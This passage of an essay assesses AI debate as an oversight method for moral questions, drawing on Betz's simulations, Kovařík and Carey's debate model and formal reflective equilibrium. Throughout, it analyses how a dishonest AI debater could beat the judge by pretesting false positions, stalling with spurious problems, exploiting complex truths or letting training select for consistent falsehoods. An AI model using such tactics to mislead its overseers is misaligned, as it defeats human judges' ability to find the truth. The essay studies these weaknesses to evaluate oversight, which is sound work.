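| 0.05 | 36% | about 41 |
| 0.01 | 82% | about 210 |
| 0.001 | 98% | about 2,100 |

The assumption that the questions are independent favours Alice. Someone who has answered ten questions without a contradiction has probably thought the view through, and is less likely than average to slip on the eleventh. Suppose half of all false positions have a *p* of 0.2 and the other half are perfectly consistent, with a *p* of zero. The average is still 0.1, but the chance of answering twenty questions without a contradiction is now about 51%, and further questioning cannot bring it below 50%.

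### Betz's model of debate

Moral claims are less obviously connected than neighbouring parts of a photograph, and it often takes an argument to connect them. In *Debate Dynamics*, the philosopher Gregor Betz (2013) used computer simulations to study whether exchanging arguments brings opponents closer to agreement and to the truth. His framework is the *theory of dialectical structures*, which Kopecky (2025) explains and extends in *Polarisation, diversity, and dialectical structures*.

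A debate in this theory concerns a fixed number of sentences, *n*. A complete position marks each sentence as true or false, so there are 2ⁿ complete positions. An argument consists of premises and a conclusion, and all the debaters accept that the conclusion follows, although they may disagree about the premises. Each argument therefore rules out every position that marks its premises as true and its conclusion as false. The positions that no argument has ruled out are *coherent*. In one of Kopecky's examples, which has five sentences, two arguments reduce the 32 positions to 26.

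Betz measures how far this process has gone by the debate's *inferential density*. If *σ* is the number of coherent positions left, then

density = (*n* − log₂ *σ*) / *n*

The density is 0 before anyone has argued and 1 when a single position remains. For the example with two arguments it is only about 0.06. Kopecky also considers a debate over twenty sentences with a density of 0.4, in which a debater can settle an average of twelve sentences freely before the arguments determine the rest. This leaves 2¹², or 4,096, coherent positions. At most one of them is true throughout, so a debater who wants a consistent position containing a mistake has at least 4,095 to choose from. At a density of 0.8, sixteen positions would be left.

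In the simulations, debaters start with positions and take turns adding arguments. A debater whose position becomes incoherent moves to a coherent one that changes as few of their opinions as possible. To study truth, the modeller designates one position as the true one and counts how many sentences each debater has right. Betz found that argument tends to bring debaters closer to the truth as the density rises, hence his subtitle, *How Controversy Improves Our Beliefs*. If no argument ever rules out the true position, debaters must eventually reach it, because at a density of 1 it is the only coherent position left.

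Earlier in the debate, an argument can easily do harm. Suppose that U and F are true and P is false. Bob accepts all three, so he has two out of three right. The argument from U and F to the denial of P rules his position out, but he can make it coherent by rejecting any one of the three. If he rejects P, he has all three right, but if he rejects U or F, he has only one right. If he chooses at random, he ends up with 1.67 true beliefs on average, down from 2.

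Bob lost accuracy because he started out mostly right. A debater with one of the three sentences right would gain a third of a true belief on average from such a refutation, and one with none right would gain a whole one. If the first argument is equally likely to refute any of the seven false positions, the average gain is one seventh of a true belief. So refutation helps slightly on average in this model, but it doesn't help debaters who were already mostly right. Real debaters may do better by giving up whichever claim is least plausible, if they judge plausibility well.

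Handfield, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate*, adapted Betz's framework to test which ways of arguing work best. Two debaters argued about a few sentences, each following a fixed rule for choosing premises and conclusions. Pairs generally ended up with the most accurate beliefs if at least one debater used a *bold* strategy, arguing from premises that a person accepts to a conclusion that the same person rejects, as Alice does with Bob. Pairs did much worse when both debaters chose arguments that let at least one of them keep every opinion.

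These results assume that no argument rules out the truth. When Handfield and colleagues let debaters sometimes accept an invalid argument, the debaters could eliminate the true position, and further arguments could then lead them away from it. Under those conditions, less argumentative strategies did better in long debates. This matters for moral debate, where an argument is often valid only with a bridge premise. Kopecky notes that one can treat most everyday arguments as valid by supplying an unstated premise. If the debaters accept Alice's argument from dogs to pigs without noticing that it needs the premise "there is no morally relevant difference", and that premise is false, they have eliminated the true position and every later argument builds on the mistake.

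Even debaters who reason perfectly may not converge early in a debate. Kopecky found that groups whose members kept arguing for their own beliefs from their own premises tended to polarise, even though they responded rationally to every argument. Groups depolarised when members took account of what the others believed.

An AI debate also differs from all these simulations in its purpose. Handfield and colleagues' debaters aim to hold true beliefs, though they dislike changing their minds. Bob aims to win, and he can't do that by switching answers, so only the judge can move towards the truth.

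### Positions chosen to survive

Bob can choose which false position to defend. Suppose he expects twenty questions and tries out ten different false positions on them before the debate. If *p* is 0.1, each position has a 12% chance of surviving. If the positions survive or fail independently, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.878¹⁰, or about 73%. False positions are still as risky on average as before, but Alice will face one that Bob chose because it survived his test.

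Bob can also look for positions with few links to other claims that Alice could question. If he defends eating meat by saying that pigs hardly suffer, he has to answer questions about nerves, stress hormones and squealing, and the judge can look up some of the answers. He avoids all of those questions if he says instead that only members of our own species have moral claims on us.

Training could also produce consistent false positions without any planning by the debater, because it reinforces whatever wins. If the judge reliably penalises contradictions, false positions that lead to them lose and become rarer, while consistent ones keep winning. The more reliable the judge is, the more strongly training selects against contradictions, which gradually removes the ones that were supposed to help the judge.

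The truthful debater also improves with training. Suppose that at first each question exposes a contradiction in a false position with probability 0.1, and in a truthful debater's position with probability 0.05, because truthful debaters make mistakes too. After twenty questions, no contradiction has been exposed in 36% of truthful debaters' positions and 12% of false ones, a gap of 24 percentage points. If training reduces both probabilities by a factor of ten, these figures rise to 90% and 82%, and the gap falls to 9 points. The gap approaches zero as both probabilities do.

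How far training can lower *p* depends on the subject. In the photograph game, no amount of practice lets a liar make the edges of the picture fit the wrong animal. But a moral position has to fit the other things its defender says, and the defender can choose those too, at least until some become too implausible to say in front of the judge.

### Complicated truths and simple falsehoods

In the model so far, Alice finds every contradiction her questions expose, and the judge never sees one that isn't there. Both assumptions are doubtful, and mistakes by Alice or the judge may favour the false answer.

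Suppose the truth about lying is complicated. Lying is usually wrong, but it is fine to mislead a murderer about where his victim is hiding, to bluff at poker, and to keep a surprise party secret. Alice defends this view, and Bob defends the view that lying is always wrong. Bob asks why Alice may deceive people for money at a card table but not when she sells a car. She answers that poker players, unlike car buyers, have agreed to a game that includes bluffing. Bob then points out that the guest of honour at a surprise party never agreed to be deceived, so Alice needs another answer.

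None of Alice's verdicts strictly contradict each other. But Bob can make each accusation in one sentence, while Alice needs several to reply, so the judge repeatedly watches her explain herself. Bob, meanwhile, gives the same answer to every question. If the judge thinks Alice has contradicted herself on 10% of the questions and Bob on 2%, then after twenty questions Alice will have seemed consistent throughout in 12% of debates and Bob in 67%. The judge may well find it absurd that Bob wouldn't lie to the murderer, but that is a moral judgment, and the argument from consistency was meant to work without one.

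Kovařík and Carey found similar problems in their mathematical model, even though its judge updates perfectly on each fact the debaters reveal. They call a question *unfair* if one side needs a more complex argument than the other. For example, the true answer may be "yes" only because twelve separate facts all hold. The honest debater then has to reveal all twelve, while the dishonest one only has to avoid revealing any. If the number of relevant facts exceeds the number of rounds, the judge's final answer can be as wrong as possible.

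Their model also allows stalling. The dishonest debater reveals a fact that seems to rule out the true answer, such as an unexpected problem. The judge's confidence in the true answer drops to zero until the honest debater reveals a second unexpected fact that solves the problem. The two facts cancel out, but the honest debater has used up a turn. Kovařík and Carey show how to design questions with many such problems, or with ones that each take several turns to explain away, so that the judge runs out of patience before hearing the honest debater's main argument. A false accusation of inconsistency could work the same way.

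Exceptions can themselves have exceptions, which resembles an *unstable* debate. In one version, the judge is confident after every round but changes sides each time, so whoever speaks last wins. Complicated views don't deserve extra trust, because Bob can just as easily add an exception to a false rule whenever Alice finds a counterexample.

### When both debaters make the accusation

Irving and colleagues want a strict judge, who lets a debater win by refuting just one of the opponent's arguments, even if the opponent gave several. Without this rule, one short exchange could not stand in for all the arguments the debaters might have made. Irving and colleagues worried that people would find the rule unintuitive, and might keep believing an emotionally convincing point after learning that the same debater's weaker point was misleading.

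Some evidence suggests that debate helps judges, but little of it isolates the effect of consistency. *AI Debate Aids Assessment*, for example, compared whole formats on factual claims, so it can't show how much the judges minded a contradiction.

A strict judge also penalises truthful debaters who contradict themselves by mistake. We use the earlier figures of twenty questions to each side and chances of 0.1 and 0.05 that a question exposes a contradiction, and assume that the two debaters' errors are independent.

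| Who contradicts themselves | Share of debates |
|---|---|
| Only the debater with the false answer | 31% |
| Only the truthful debater | 8% |
| Both | 56% |
| Neither | 4% |

When only one debater contradicts themselves, that is useful evidence, because it is the one with the false answer about 80% of the time. But this happens in well under half of debates. Asking more questions makes it rarer, because with a hundred questions each, both debaters contradict themselves in more than 99% of debates. The judge would then have to compare the number of contradictions, on average about ten against five. This comparison is unreliable because a single overstated principle, such as U, can produce a separate contradiction for bacon, cosmetics and any other example Alice raises.

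The organisers can at least check whether the result depends on which debater makes the last accusation. Kovařík and Carey suggest running debates in both orders. They argue that if the order makes a large difference to who wins, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth.

A panel of judges can accept a contradiction even when each judge is consistent. Suppose three judges see that U, F and P conflict, and one rejects U, one rejects F and one rejects P. Each claim still has two votes out of three, so a panel that votes on each claim separately accepts all three, which is the same contradiction that Alice exposed in Bob's position. Kopecky, partly in joint work with Betz, simulated groups voting in this way and found that inconsistent majorities became much more likely as the members' opinions became more diverse. The panel can avoid the problem by voting only on who won, but that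 vote doesn't establish which of Bob's claims the judges think is false.

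## Reflective equilibrium as a stronger test than consistency

Bob can easily escape Alice's contradiction about bacon by adding "unless the animal was raised for food" to U, the claim that causing serious suffering for a trivial benefit is always wrong. His claims are then consistent, and a judge who can check only for consistency has to accept them. Most people would still think he had cheated a little, because the exception's only purpose is to protect his answer.

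*Reflective equilibrium* is the best-known attempt to explain what is wrong with a move like this. A person reaches it by adjusting their moral judgments and general principles until they fit together.

### Goodman's circle and Rawls's method

Nelson Goodman described the procedure in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), although he was writing about logic. People defend an inference by pointing to a rule that permits it, and defend the rule by pointing out that they accept the inferences it permits. They change a rule if it permits an inference they can't accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they aren't willing to change. Goodman admitted that this looked flagrantly circular but thought the circle was virtuous, as Freivogel recounts in his doctoral thesis on the method, *Virtuously Circular* (2023).

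John Rawls named the procedure and made it famous in ethics with *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He wanted people to start from *considered judgments*, which they make under favourable conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* lists three. The person must be able to reach the right decision, for example by knowing the facts. Their circumstances must allow it, so they can't be frightened or upset. And they must want to reach it, so they can't stand to gain or lose from the answer. A debater who is trying to win does stand to gain, so they fail the third condition on every subject.

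An equilibrium is *narrow* if a person's judgments fit their principles, and *wide* if both also fit their background theories, such as theories about what animals feel or what morality is for. Suppose Bob thinks that cruelty to dogs is wrong and cruelty to pigs isn't, and explains this with the principle that only animals people keep as companions matter morally. His judgments fit his principle, so he has a narrow equilibrium. But if he also believes that pain is bad because of how it feels, that theory doesn't explain why it should matter whether people keep the animal as a companion. He needs a better explanation to reach a wide equilibrium.

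### Faults in a consistent position

Bob's exception for farm animals is *ad hoc*, meaning that he added it only to save one verdict. He could avoid exceptions by giving up principles and listing his verdicts: burning a dog is wrong, starving a horse is wrong, buying bacon is fine. The list is consistent, but it doesn't explain the verdicts or give any guidance about other cases.

Bob could also go to the other extreme and say that nothing anyone does to an animal is wrong. This principle is simple and consistent, and it covers every case. But it requires him to give up the judgment he had most reason to trust, that burning a dog for amusement is wrong. He started out certain of that, probably more certain than he was that eating bacon is acceptable.

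To reach reflective equilibrium, Bob has to find a compromise between a long list of verdicts, which keeps all his judgments, and one sweeping principle, which explains a lot but loses some of them. This is more demanding than consistency, and Baumberger and Brun argue in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding* that reflective equilibrium also takes more than coherence. Bob can use it to choose among his three repairs of U, F and P by comparing the positions they would leave him with.

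### A formal model

Critics have long complained that words like "fit" are too vague to rule anything out. In reply, *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) presents a model that a computer can run. The model uses the framework of Betz's debate simulations, with a fixed list of sentences, their negations, and arguments that everyone accepts as valid.

A person in the model has *commitments*, which are the sentences they accept, and a *theory*, which is a set of sentences that serve as principles. The theory must be consistent. The commitments must not include both a sentence and its negation, but they may contain a less obvious contradiction, as Bob's did.

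Three measures determine how good the combination is.

- *Account* is how closely the theory's implications match the commitments. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply adds a penalty of 1. Each sentence the theory implies on which the person has no view adds 0.3.
- *Systematicity* is how much the theory implies relative to its number of principles.
- *Faithfulness* is how much of the starting position the person has kept. Each starting commitment they have dropped or reversed counts as lost, but new commitments cost nothing.

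If *n* is the number of sentences on the list, not counting negations, then

account = 1 − (total penalty / *n*)²

systematicity = 1 − ((number of principles − 1) / number of sentences implied)²

faithfulness = 1 − (starting commitments lost / *n*)²

The sentences a theory implies include its own principles. A theory with no principles gets a systematicity of 0. Because of the squares, a first small misfit costs very little and later ones cost more. The overall score is a weighted sum,

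score = *a* × account + *s* × systematicity + *f* × faithfulness

where the weights *a*, *s* and *f* add up to 1.

The person improves their score by alternating between two steps.

1. Keep the commitments and choose the theory that gives the highest score.
2. Keep the theory and choose the commitments that give the highest score, measuring faithfulness against the original starting commitments.

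In a tie, the person keeps what they have if it is among the best options, and otherwise chooses at random. They stop when neither step changes anything, which Beisbart and colleagues call a *fixed point*. The process always reaches a fixed point because every change raises the score, so the person never returns to an earlier position, and a finite list of sentences allows only finitely many positions.

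The fixed point may not have the highest possible score, because some improvements require changing the theory and the commitments at the same time. Beisbart and colleagues call a position a *full* reflective equilibrium only if it has the highest possible score and its theory implies all of the person's commitments and nothing else.

### A worked example

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates the model with four sentences about sacrificing one person to save five. In slightly simpler words, they are:

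- J: A judge must not frame an innocent person and have her executed to stop rioters killing five hostages.
- D: A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five.
- B: A bystander must not push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley and save five.
- K: A person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone.

Suppose Bob starts with the claims J, D and B, which many people believe. These are consistent, so Alice has no contradiction to expose. Another claim, K, implies J and B but also implies that D is false. Freivogel weights account at 0.55, systematicity at 0.35 and faithfulness at 0.10.

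Bob first looks for a theory. If he chooses K alone, the theory contradicts his commitment to D, which carries a penalty of 1, and implies K, on which he had no view, which carries a penalty of 0.3. Account is therefore 1 − (1.3/4)², or 0.894. Systematicity is 1 because the theory has only one principle. He could instead adopt J, D and B as his principles. Account would then be almost perfect, but he would need three principles to imply four sentences (the fourth is the negation of K), so systematicity would be 1 − (2/4)², or 0.75.

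| Position | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments J, D, B; theory J, D, B | 0.994 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.909 |
| Commitments J, D, B; theory K | 0.894 | 1 | 1 | 0.942 |
| Commitments J, not D, B, K; theory K | 1 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.994 |

K gives the higher score, so Bob adopts it. He then adjusts his commitments to fit the theory by accepting K and reversing his view of D. He loses one of his starting commitments, but the fit is now perfect. Changing the theory or the commitments again can't improve the score, so Bob has reached a full equilibrium, in which the bystander may not divert the trolley. Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose 2008 article is the source of the example, came to the same conclusion.

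The result depends on the weights, as the same four sentences show.

| Weights: account, systematicity, faithfulness | Final theory | May the bystander divert? | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | K | No | Yes |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | J, D, B | Yes | Yes |
| 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 | K | Yes | No |

With the second set of weights, which Freivogel also uses in his simulations, Bob keeps all his judgments and rejects K. This outcome scores 0.975, and the other consistent outcome scores 0.973. If the result of a debate depends on the bystander's case, it therefore depends on a difference of less than 0.003.

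With the third set, Bob adopts K as his principle but still believes D, which K contradicts. He knows the principle doesn't fit, but he cares less about fit than about elegance or loyalty to his old judgments. So a high score doesn't even guarantee consistency. Freivogel's thesis confirms that a heavy weight on faithfulness can make the model accept inconsistency. A judge who wants a test at least as strong as a consistency check has to require consistency separately, as the definition of a full equilibrium does.

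### What the simulations found

Beisbart and colleagues first tried the model on a list of seven sentences. In one case, the starting commitments contradicted each other, and the process dropped the one that was hardest to combine with the rest under a single principle. In another, two principles fitted the commitments equally well, so there were two best outcomes and the process picked one at random. The researchers then ran the model from 500 random starting points. It reached the highest possible score 95% of the time, and 75% of those outcomes were full equilibria. When they kept their original cases and varied the weights instead, the figures were 88% and 65%.

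Two careful people who start from different judgments may not reach the same equilibrium. Freivogel generated 13,000 random sets of arguments about seven sentences and gave each set two random starting positions. Of the 26,000 starting positions, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, and 77% of those led to only one. The rest could lead to several, depending on how ties were randomly broken. In 2,444 pairs, each starting position led to exactly one full equilibrium, but both reached the same one in only 27% of those pairs.

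The process did increase agreement. The share of pairs of positions that were compatible, meaning that someone could hold both without contradiction, rose from 7% to 31%. Part of this increase came from removing contradictions within positions rather than from people moving closer together. A pair counts as incompatible if either position contradicts itself, which random starting positions often do and full equilibria never do. The process also made 17% of the initially compatible pairs incompatible.

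Freivogel also tested the complaint that anyone can use this method to justify anything. For 30 sets of arguments, he tried every possible starting position, 2,186 for each set. Typically about 870 of them led to a full equilibrium, but to only about 22 different ones, so the method rules out a great deal. However, in all 30 sets, every sentence appeared in some equilibrium and its negation in another. A debater free to choose his starting judgments could therefore have found an equilibrium containing whichever answer he had to defend.

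How much people agree in the end depends on the weights.

| Weights: account, systematicity, faithfulness | Same equilibrium | Compatible before | Compatible after | Typical number of equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 34% | 18% | 57% | 16 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 27% | 7% | 31% | 22 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 31% | 5% | 31% | 32 |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 24% | 13% | 30% | 33 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 15% | 13% | 23% | 55 |

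In Freivogel's simulations, people agreed most when systematicity had the most weight and least when it had the least. Freivogel thinks critics of reflective equilibrium have overlooked this. But the sentences in these simulations have no content, and he designates none of them as true, whereas Betz's simulations had a true position for debaters to approach. Freivogel's results show that a preference for simple theories leads people to agree, but the view they agree on might still be wrong.

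A related worry is that the method is too conservative, so that someone who starts with prejudices only makes them more consistent. The conference poster *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?* (Freivogel) compared the model with two deliberately simple rules over 11,250 set-ups. One rule finds a minimal set of principles for the starting commitments and fits the commitments to them. The other keeps all the commitments if they are consistent, and otherwise deletes one at random. The model beat these rules for some weights, generally those that favoured account and systematicity. For others it did worse, even at removing inconsistencies. The comparison tests whether the process can remove contradictions and change people's views substantially, but it can't show that the process removes prejudices, because the sentences in the simulation have no meaning and so none can be identified as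 a prejudice.

The thesis includes a broader search of 276,000 set-ups across 276 sets of weights. Among the fixed points with the highest possible score, an average of 74% were full equilibria when account had more weight than faithfulness, compared with 13% when it didn't. Freivogel used searches like this to choose the weights for his other simulations, so his results on agreement come mostly from weights under which the model works well.

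In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested the original model and three variations. Some versions allowed only one opinion to change at a time, which is closer to how people think. The results depended so much on the weights and the number of sentences that they declined to draw a general conclusion about which version was best.

The agents in these simulations don't communicate with each other. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) object to picturing people as "epistemic hermits" who each match their own judgments about cases to their own principles. In their view, people discuss their judgments with each other and want an equilibrium they can share. Freivogel similarly suggests that people who reach very different equilibria should treat this as a reason to reconsider.

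### What Alice can demand from Bob

Under this standard, Alice can ask Bob not only to be consistent but also to give a principle that implies his verdict on bacon. She can then ask what else that principle implies. Before the debate, the organisers could agree on a list of twenty cases with both debaters and record their verdicts. The judge could then count, without relying on any moral opinion, how many of Bob's verdicts follow from his principles and how many contradict them.

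Alice can also ask whether Bob's exception makes his theory more systematic. Freivogel's thesis shows that, in the model, adding principles to a theory that already has at least two makes it more systematic only when the number of principles, minus one, grows by a smaller proportion than the number of sentences they imply. If Bob has three principles that imply ten sentences, a fourth helps only if all four imply more than fifteen. An exception that only permits eating bacon will fail this test, and the judge can again check this by counting, here the principles and the sentences they imply.

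Unfortunately, Bob can write the exception into an existing principle, as he did with U. The model treats every sentence as a single unit, however many clauses it has. Beisbart and colleagues suggest leaving complicated sentences off the list, but then somebody has to decide which sentences are too complicated. "Killing is wrong except in self-defence" also has an exception, but few people would call it ad hoc. The difference is that self-defence seems to matter morally, and a judge who relies on that is using a moral opinion again.

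The count can also mislead because any theory with a single principle gets a systematicity of 1, even if that principle implies nothing beyond itself. Freivogel counts this as a flaw in the measure. It would help Bob in the debate about lying, where he held that lying is always wrong and Alice defended a rule with several exceptions. But Alice's disadvantage shrinks as her principles imply more sentences. If she needs four principles, her systematicity is 0.86 when they imply eight sentences and 0.98 when they imply 24. She should therefore ask for a long list of cases, which would also give her more chances to find ones, such as lying to a murderer, where Bob's principle contradicts what he would otherwise say.

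The record of commitments shows which starting judgments Bob has abandoned. If he began by condemning cruelty to dogs and ended by permitting it, Alice can point to both statements. The judge can verify that Bob changed his mind, but needs a moral view to decide whether the change was an improvement. The judge can look up some parts of background theories, such as whether pigs feel pain, but not others, such as whether morality is an agreement among people who can bargain with each other.

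Nobody can expect Bob to prove that his position is the best available. With seven sentences, the computer had only about two thousand sets of commitments to compare, but Freivogel mentions a realistic application of the method with more than a hundred elements, which would allow over 3¹⁰⁰ positions, a number with 48 digits. Alice has an easier task, because she can show that Bob's position isn't the best by describing just one that scores higher. If both debaters accept the list of sentences, the arguments and the weights, the judge can check her claim by calculating the scores of the two positions. In this respect the test resembles a consistency check, where refuting a position is also easier than vindicating it.

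### Who chooses the weights and the starting judgments

Alice and Bob have no reason to accept the same weights. In the trolley example, if systematicity weighs more than a quarter as much as faithfulness, the outcome in which diverting is wrong beats the one in which Bob keeps all his judgments. A defender of common-sense morality will want to give faithfulness a lot of weight, while someone who thinks moral intuitions are mostly prejudice, as critics of Rawls's method such as Peter Singer have suspected, will want to give it very little. Each can use their own weights to show that the other's position falls short, and neither has made a mistake in logic.

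Beisbart and colleagues describe three ways to settle the weights. The weights could be part of the method itself, though its supporters would still have to specify them. They could depend on the topic. Or each person could choose their own, though the results might then seem arbitrary. The last option wouldn't work in a debate, because Bob would choose whichever weights suited him.

The organisers could fix the weights before the debaters see the question. They needn't agree on exact numbers, because Beisbart and colleagues proved that if several sets of weights give the same best positions for the same starting judgments and arguments, then any weighted average of those sets does too. Organisers who can agree only on a range could test the corners of that range and accept a result if it is the same at all of them. This protects the verdict against small disagreements about the weights,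 but it doesn't help when reasonable people disagree by enough to change the outcome, as they often will in moral debates.

*Probabilifying reflective equilibrium* (Dellsén, 2024) offers a version of the method based on probabilities, in which a person is in equilibrium when the claims they accept are in harmony with their credences. A judge could use this version without assigning weights to account or faithfulness. But the result would then depend heavily on the judge's moral credences, which already determined which of U, F and P to reject.

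The choice of starting judgments can matter even more than the weights. Suppose the organisers leave D off Bob's list because, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman found, people's judgments about diverting the trolley change with the order of the questions. Bob now starts with only J and B. K implies both, so he can adopt K as his single principle without giving up either judgment, and account, systematicity and faithfulness are all 1. No position can score higher under any weights, so by leaving out D the organisers have already decided that the bystander may not divert the trolley.

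Rawls's conditions would justify some filtering of this kind. Rechnitzer and Schmidt, however, argue in *Reflective Equilibrium is Enough* that although ignoring judgments that are probably distorted has some appeal, the method works better if people examine them as part of the process. On that view, Bob should start with D and let Alice argue that his belief in it is unreliable. Ellis and McBrayer (2019) discuss the objection that the method gives people no principled reason to rely on some starting judgments rather than others.

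The judge could also treat some judgments as more secure than others. Beisbart and colleagues left such differences out of the model to keep it simple, so losing the judgment that slavery is wrong counts against Bob exactly as much as losing one about white lies. They say the model could easily include them. A judgment is an *anchor judgment* if it has some weight apart from how well it fits with others. Giving the most weight to the judgment about slavery would make the test stronger, and hardly anyone would object. Giving D and K different weights would settle the debate about the trolley in favour of one side.

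## Positions that are consistent but mistaken

Bob could pass every test so far and still be wrong. His claims may be consistent with each other, a principle may cover his verdict on bacon, and every copy of him may give the same answers.

If Bob is mistaken about a fact, the judge can often look it up. The difficult positions contain no contradiction or factual error but still give a false answer to at least one first-order moral question. Neither logic nor evidence about the world will expose them. The number of such positions depends on what makes a moral answer false, which philosophers disagree about.

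### What "mistaken" means in ethics

Moral realists think that moral claims are true or false whatever anyone believes. On this view, Bob can be wrong about bacon just as he can be wrong about how many moons Jupiter has, even if his beliefs are consistent. *Thinking How to Live with Each Other* (Gibbard, 2007) sets out an argument by G. E. Moore that explains why such a mistake would be hard to catch. Two people could agree on every finding of empirical science and still disagree about whether pleasure is the only thing worth wanting for its own sake. The one who is wrong could know all the facts, understand all the concepts and reason well. To know the answers to such questions, people would seem to need some power to grasp basic moral truths directly, and it is hard to see how living creatures could have acquired one.

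For constructivists, a moral claim is true if it follows from a certain standpoint. Christine Korsgaard, inspired by Kant, thinks that every agent occupies that standpoint just by valuing things and making choices, and that moral duties follow from it. If she is right, nobody can consistently reject basic morality. Anyone who rejects it contradicts something they are already committed to, and with enough skill Alice could always find the contradiction, even if nobody has found it yet.

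Sharon Street, also a constructivist, denies that anything so substantial follows from valuing things in general. On her view, what a person has reason to do depends on that person's own values, so a fully coherent agent makes no mistake about what it has reason to do.

1. A claim about what Bob has reason to do is true if it follows from Bob's values and the facts, and false otherwise.
2. Bob knows the facts and has correctly worked out what follows from his values.
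3. He accepts only the claims about his reasons that do follow.
4. So every claim he accepts about his reasons is true.

On Street's view, if Alice says that the judge has reason to avoid bacon and Bob says that Bob doesn't, they may both be right. Organisers who accept this view would have to specify whose reasons the debate is about. If the method is meant to align AI systems with human values, these would presumably be the reasons of the judge or the people the judge represents. The debate would then need to test whether Bob's answer follows from the judge's values, and it would matter little whether the answer fits Bob's other commitments.

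Gibbard is an expressivist. He proposes that to think an act morally wrong is, roughly, to think that it warrants resentment from other people and guilt in the person who did it. In his view, judging that a feeling is warranted is much like planning to have it, although people can't choose what to feel. A complete scientific account of Bob would include his conclusion that buying bacon is fine, but no further fact that made the conclusion right or wrong. A judge who calls Bob mistaken is disagreeing with his plan for how to live. The judge can do so with complete conviction even if the plan is coherent, but is then taking a moral position.

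### Hare's fanatic

R. M. Hare thought people would give up most immoral positions if they had to apply them to themselves. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), he imagined a country where creditors may have their debtors jailed. A man there wants to jail a neighbour who owes him money, but he also owes money to somebody else. According to Hare, moral judgments are *universalisable*, which means anyone who makes one about a case must make the same one about every case with the same general features, whoever is in it. So if the man says he ought to jail his neighbour, he has to accept that his own creditor ought to jail him. Hare also held that sincerely accepting a moral judgment involves wanting people to act on it. The man does not want to go to jail, so he has to withdraw his judgment that he ought to jail his neighbour.

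The argument depends on what the man wants as well as on logic. Hare therefore considered the *fanatic*, someone who cares more about an ideal than about anyone's interests, including his own. His example was a Nazi who believes that all Jews should die. Alice asks the Nazi whether this applies to every Jew, and whether it would apply to him if he turned out to be Jewish. He says yes to both. She may suspect that he agrees to the second only because he is sure he isn't Jewish. Hare imagined testing this by showing him forged but convincing evidence that his real parents, and his wife's, were Jewish. Hare thought most Nazis would then give way. The fanatic instead says that he and his family must go to the camp, and Alice has no further question that would make him contradict himself.

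The opposing debater may still be able to challenge a fanatic's factual beliefs. Historical Nazis relied on many falsehoods about Jews, and the judge could look those up. But if a fanatic's ideal does not rest on any factual claim, the judge has nothing to check.

Hare took some comfort in the thought that true fanatics are rare. That is less comforting in an AI debate, because a debater trained to win gives up nothing by answering "yes" to a hypothetical question, whereas a person who sincerely accepts his own death sentence gives up a great deal.

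In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare tried to close the gap by arguing that someone who fully imagined being the victim would come to want not to suffer this if he were in the victim's place, and would want it as strongly as the victim does. He would then have to weigh those wants against his ideal, and with millions of victims they would almost certainly outweigh it. But the fanatic contradicts himself only if he agrees that his ideal is one preference among others and that the stronger preferences should take priority. He thinks that his ideal overrides preferences. Alice's bridge premise would have to be the claim he rejects, which is close to the utilitarianism that Hare wanted to establish.

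### The man who ignores Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. Parfit thought this was plainly irrational.

But the man is not confused about anything. Alice asks whether operations hurt less on Tuesdays, and he says they don't. She asks whether somebody else will feel the pain, and he says he will feel it himself. He doesn't think Tuesdays are lucky or expect any reward. To show that he contradicts himself, Alice would have to add the premise that the day of the week makes no difference to how much a pain matters, which he denies.

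In Parfit's version the man does mind the pain once Tuesday arrives, so Alice can also question two copies of him, one frozen on Monday and one on Tuesday. They will disagree about whether he was right to choose the operation. If he has said that what he has reason to do doesn't depend on when she asks, their answers contradict each other. He can avoid the contradiction by saying that his reasons change at midnight.

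Street defended the man in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009). She argued that he seems less irrational when people imagine him in detail. If his preferences change every Tuesday, his earlier and later selves work against each other. On Monday he schemes to ensure the operation goes ahead, and on Tuesday he tries to call it off. If his preferences stay the same all week, he doesn't mind Tuesday's pain even while he is feeling it. Street calls this second character Indy. He resembles a monk who has learned to stay calm in pain, except that he has this calm only on Tuesdays.

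Richard Chappell replied in a blog post, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), that Indy is the wrong character to defend. Locked in a dungeon without a calendar, Indy could tell it was Tuesday because pain had stopped bothering him. His choices may therefore depend on what the pain is like for him rather than on the day. To separate the two, Chappell imagines offering him a choice involving a machine that can produce any experience.

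- On Tuesday, the machine gives him the whole experience of intense suffering, if necessary by convincing him that it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself.
- On Wednesday, the machine gives him only moderate suffering.

If Indy chooses Wednesday, he was never really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, his calmness no longer explains his choice. The question is good cross-examination because Indy has to say which of two motives he acts on, when both had always led him to the same decision. But if he calmly chooses Tuesday, he still hasn't contradicted himself, and Chappell can say only that Indy's indifference seems, intuitively, as irrational as before.

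The man in the example harms only himself, but Bob's view of meat can have the same structure. Bob says that serious suffering matters unless the animal was raised for food. Alice may object that this exception is as arbitrary as one for Tuesdays. Bob will answer that the reason an animal exists matters morally, unlike the day of the week. A judge has to answer a moral question to decide between them.

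### A coherent Caligula

Gibbard (1999), in *Morality as consistency in living*, imagined a more consistent version of the cruel Roman emperor Caligula, whose only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. The article discusses Korsgaard's lectures and uses this Caligula to test her claim that anyone who values anything is already committed to morality.

Her argument against him goes roughly like this.

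1. Caligula thinks that torturing people is worth doing.
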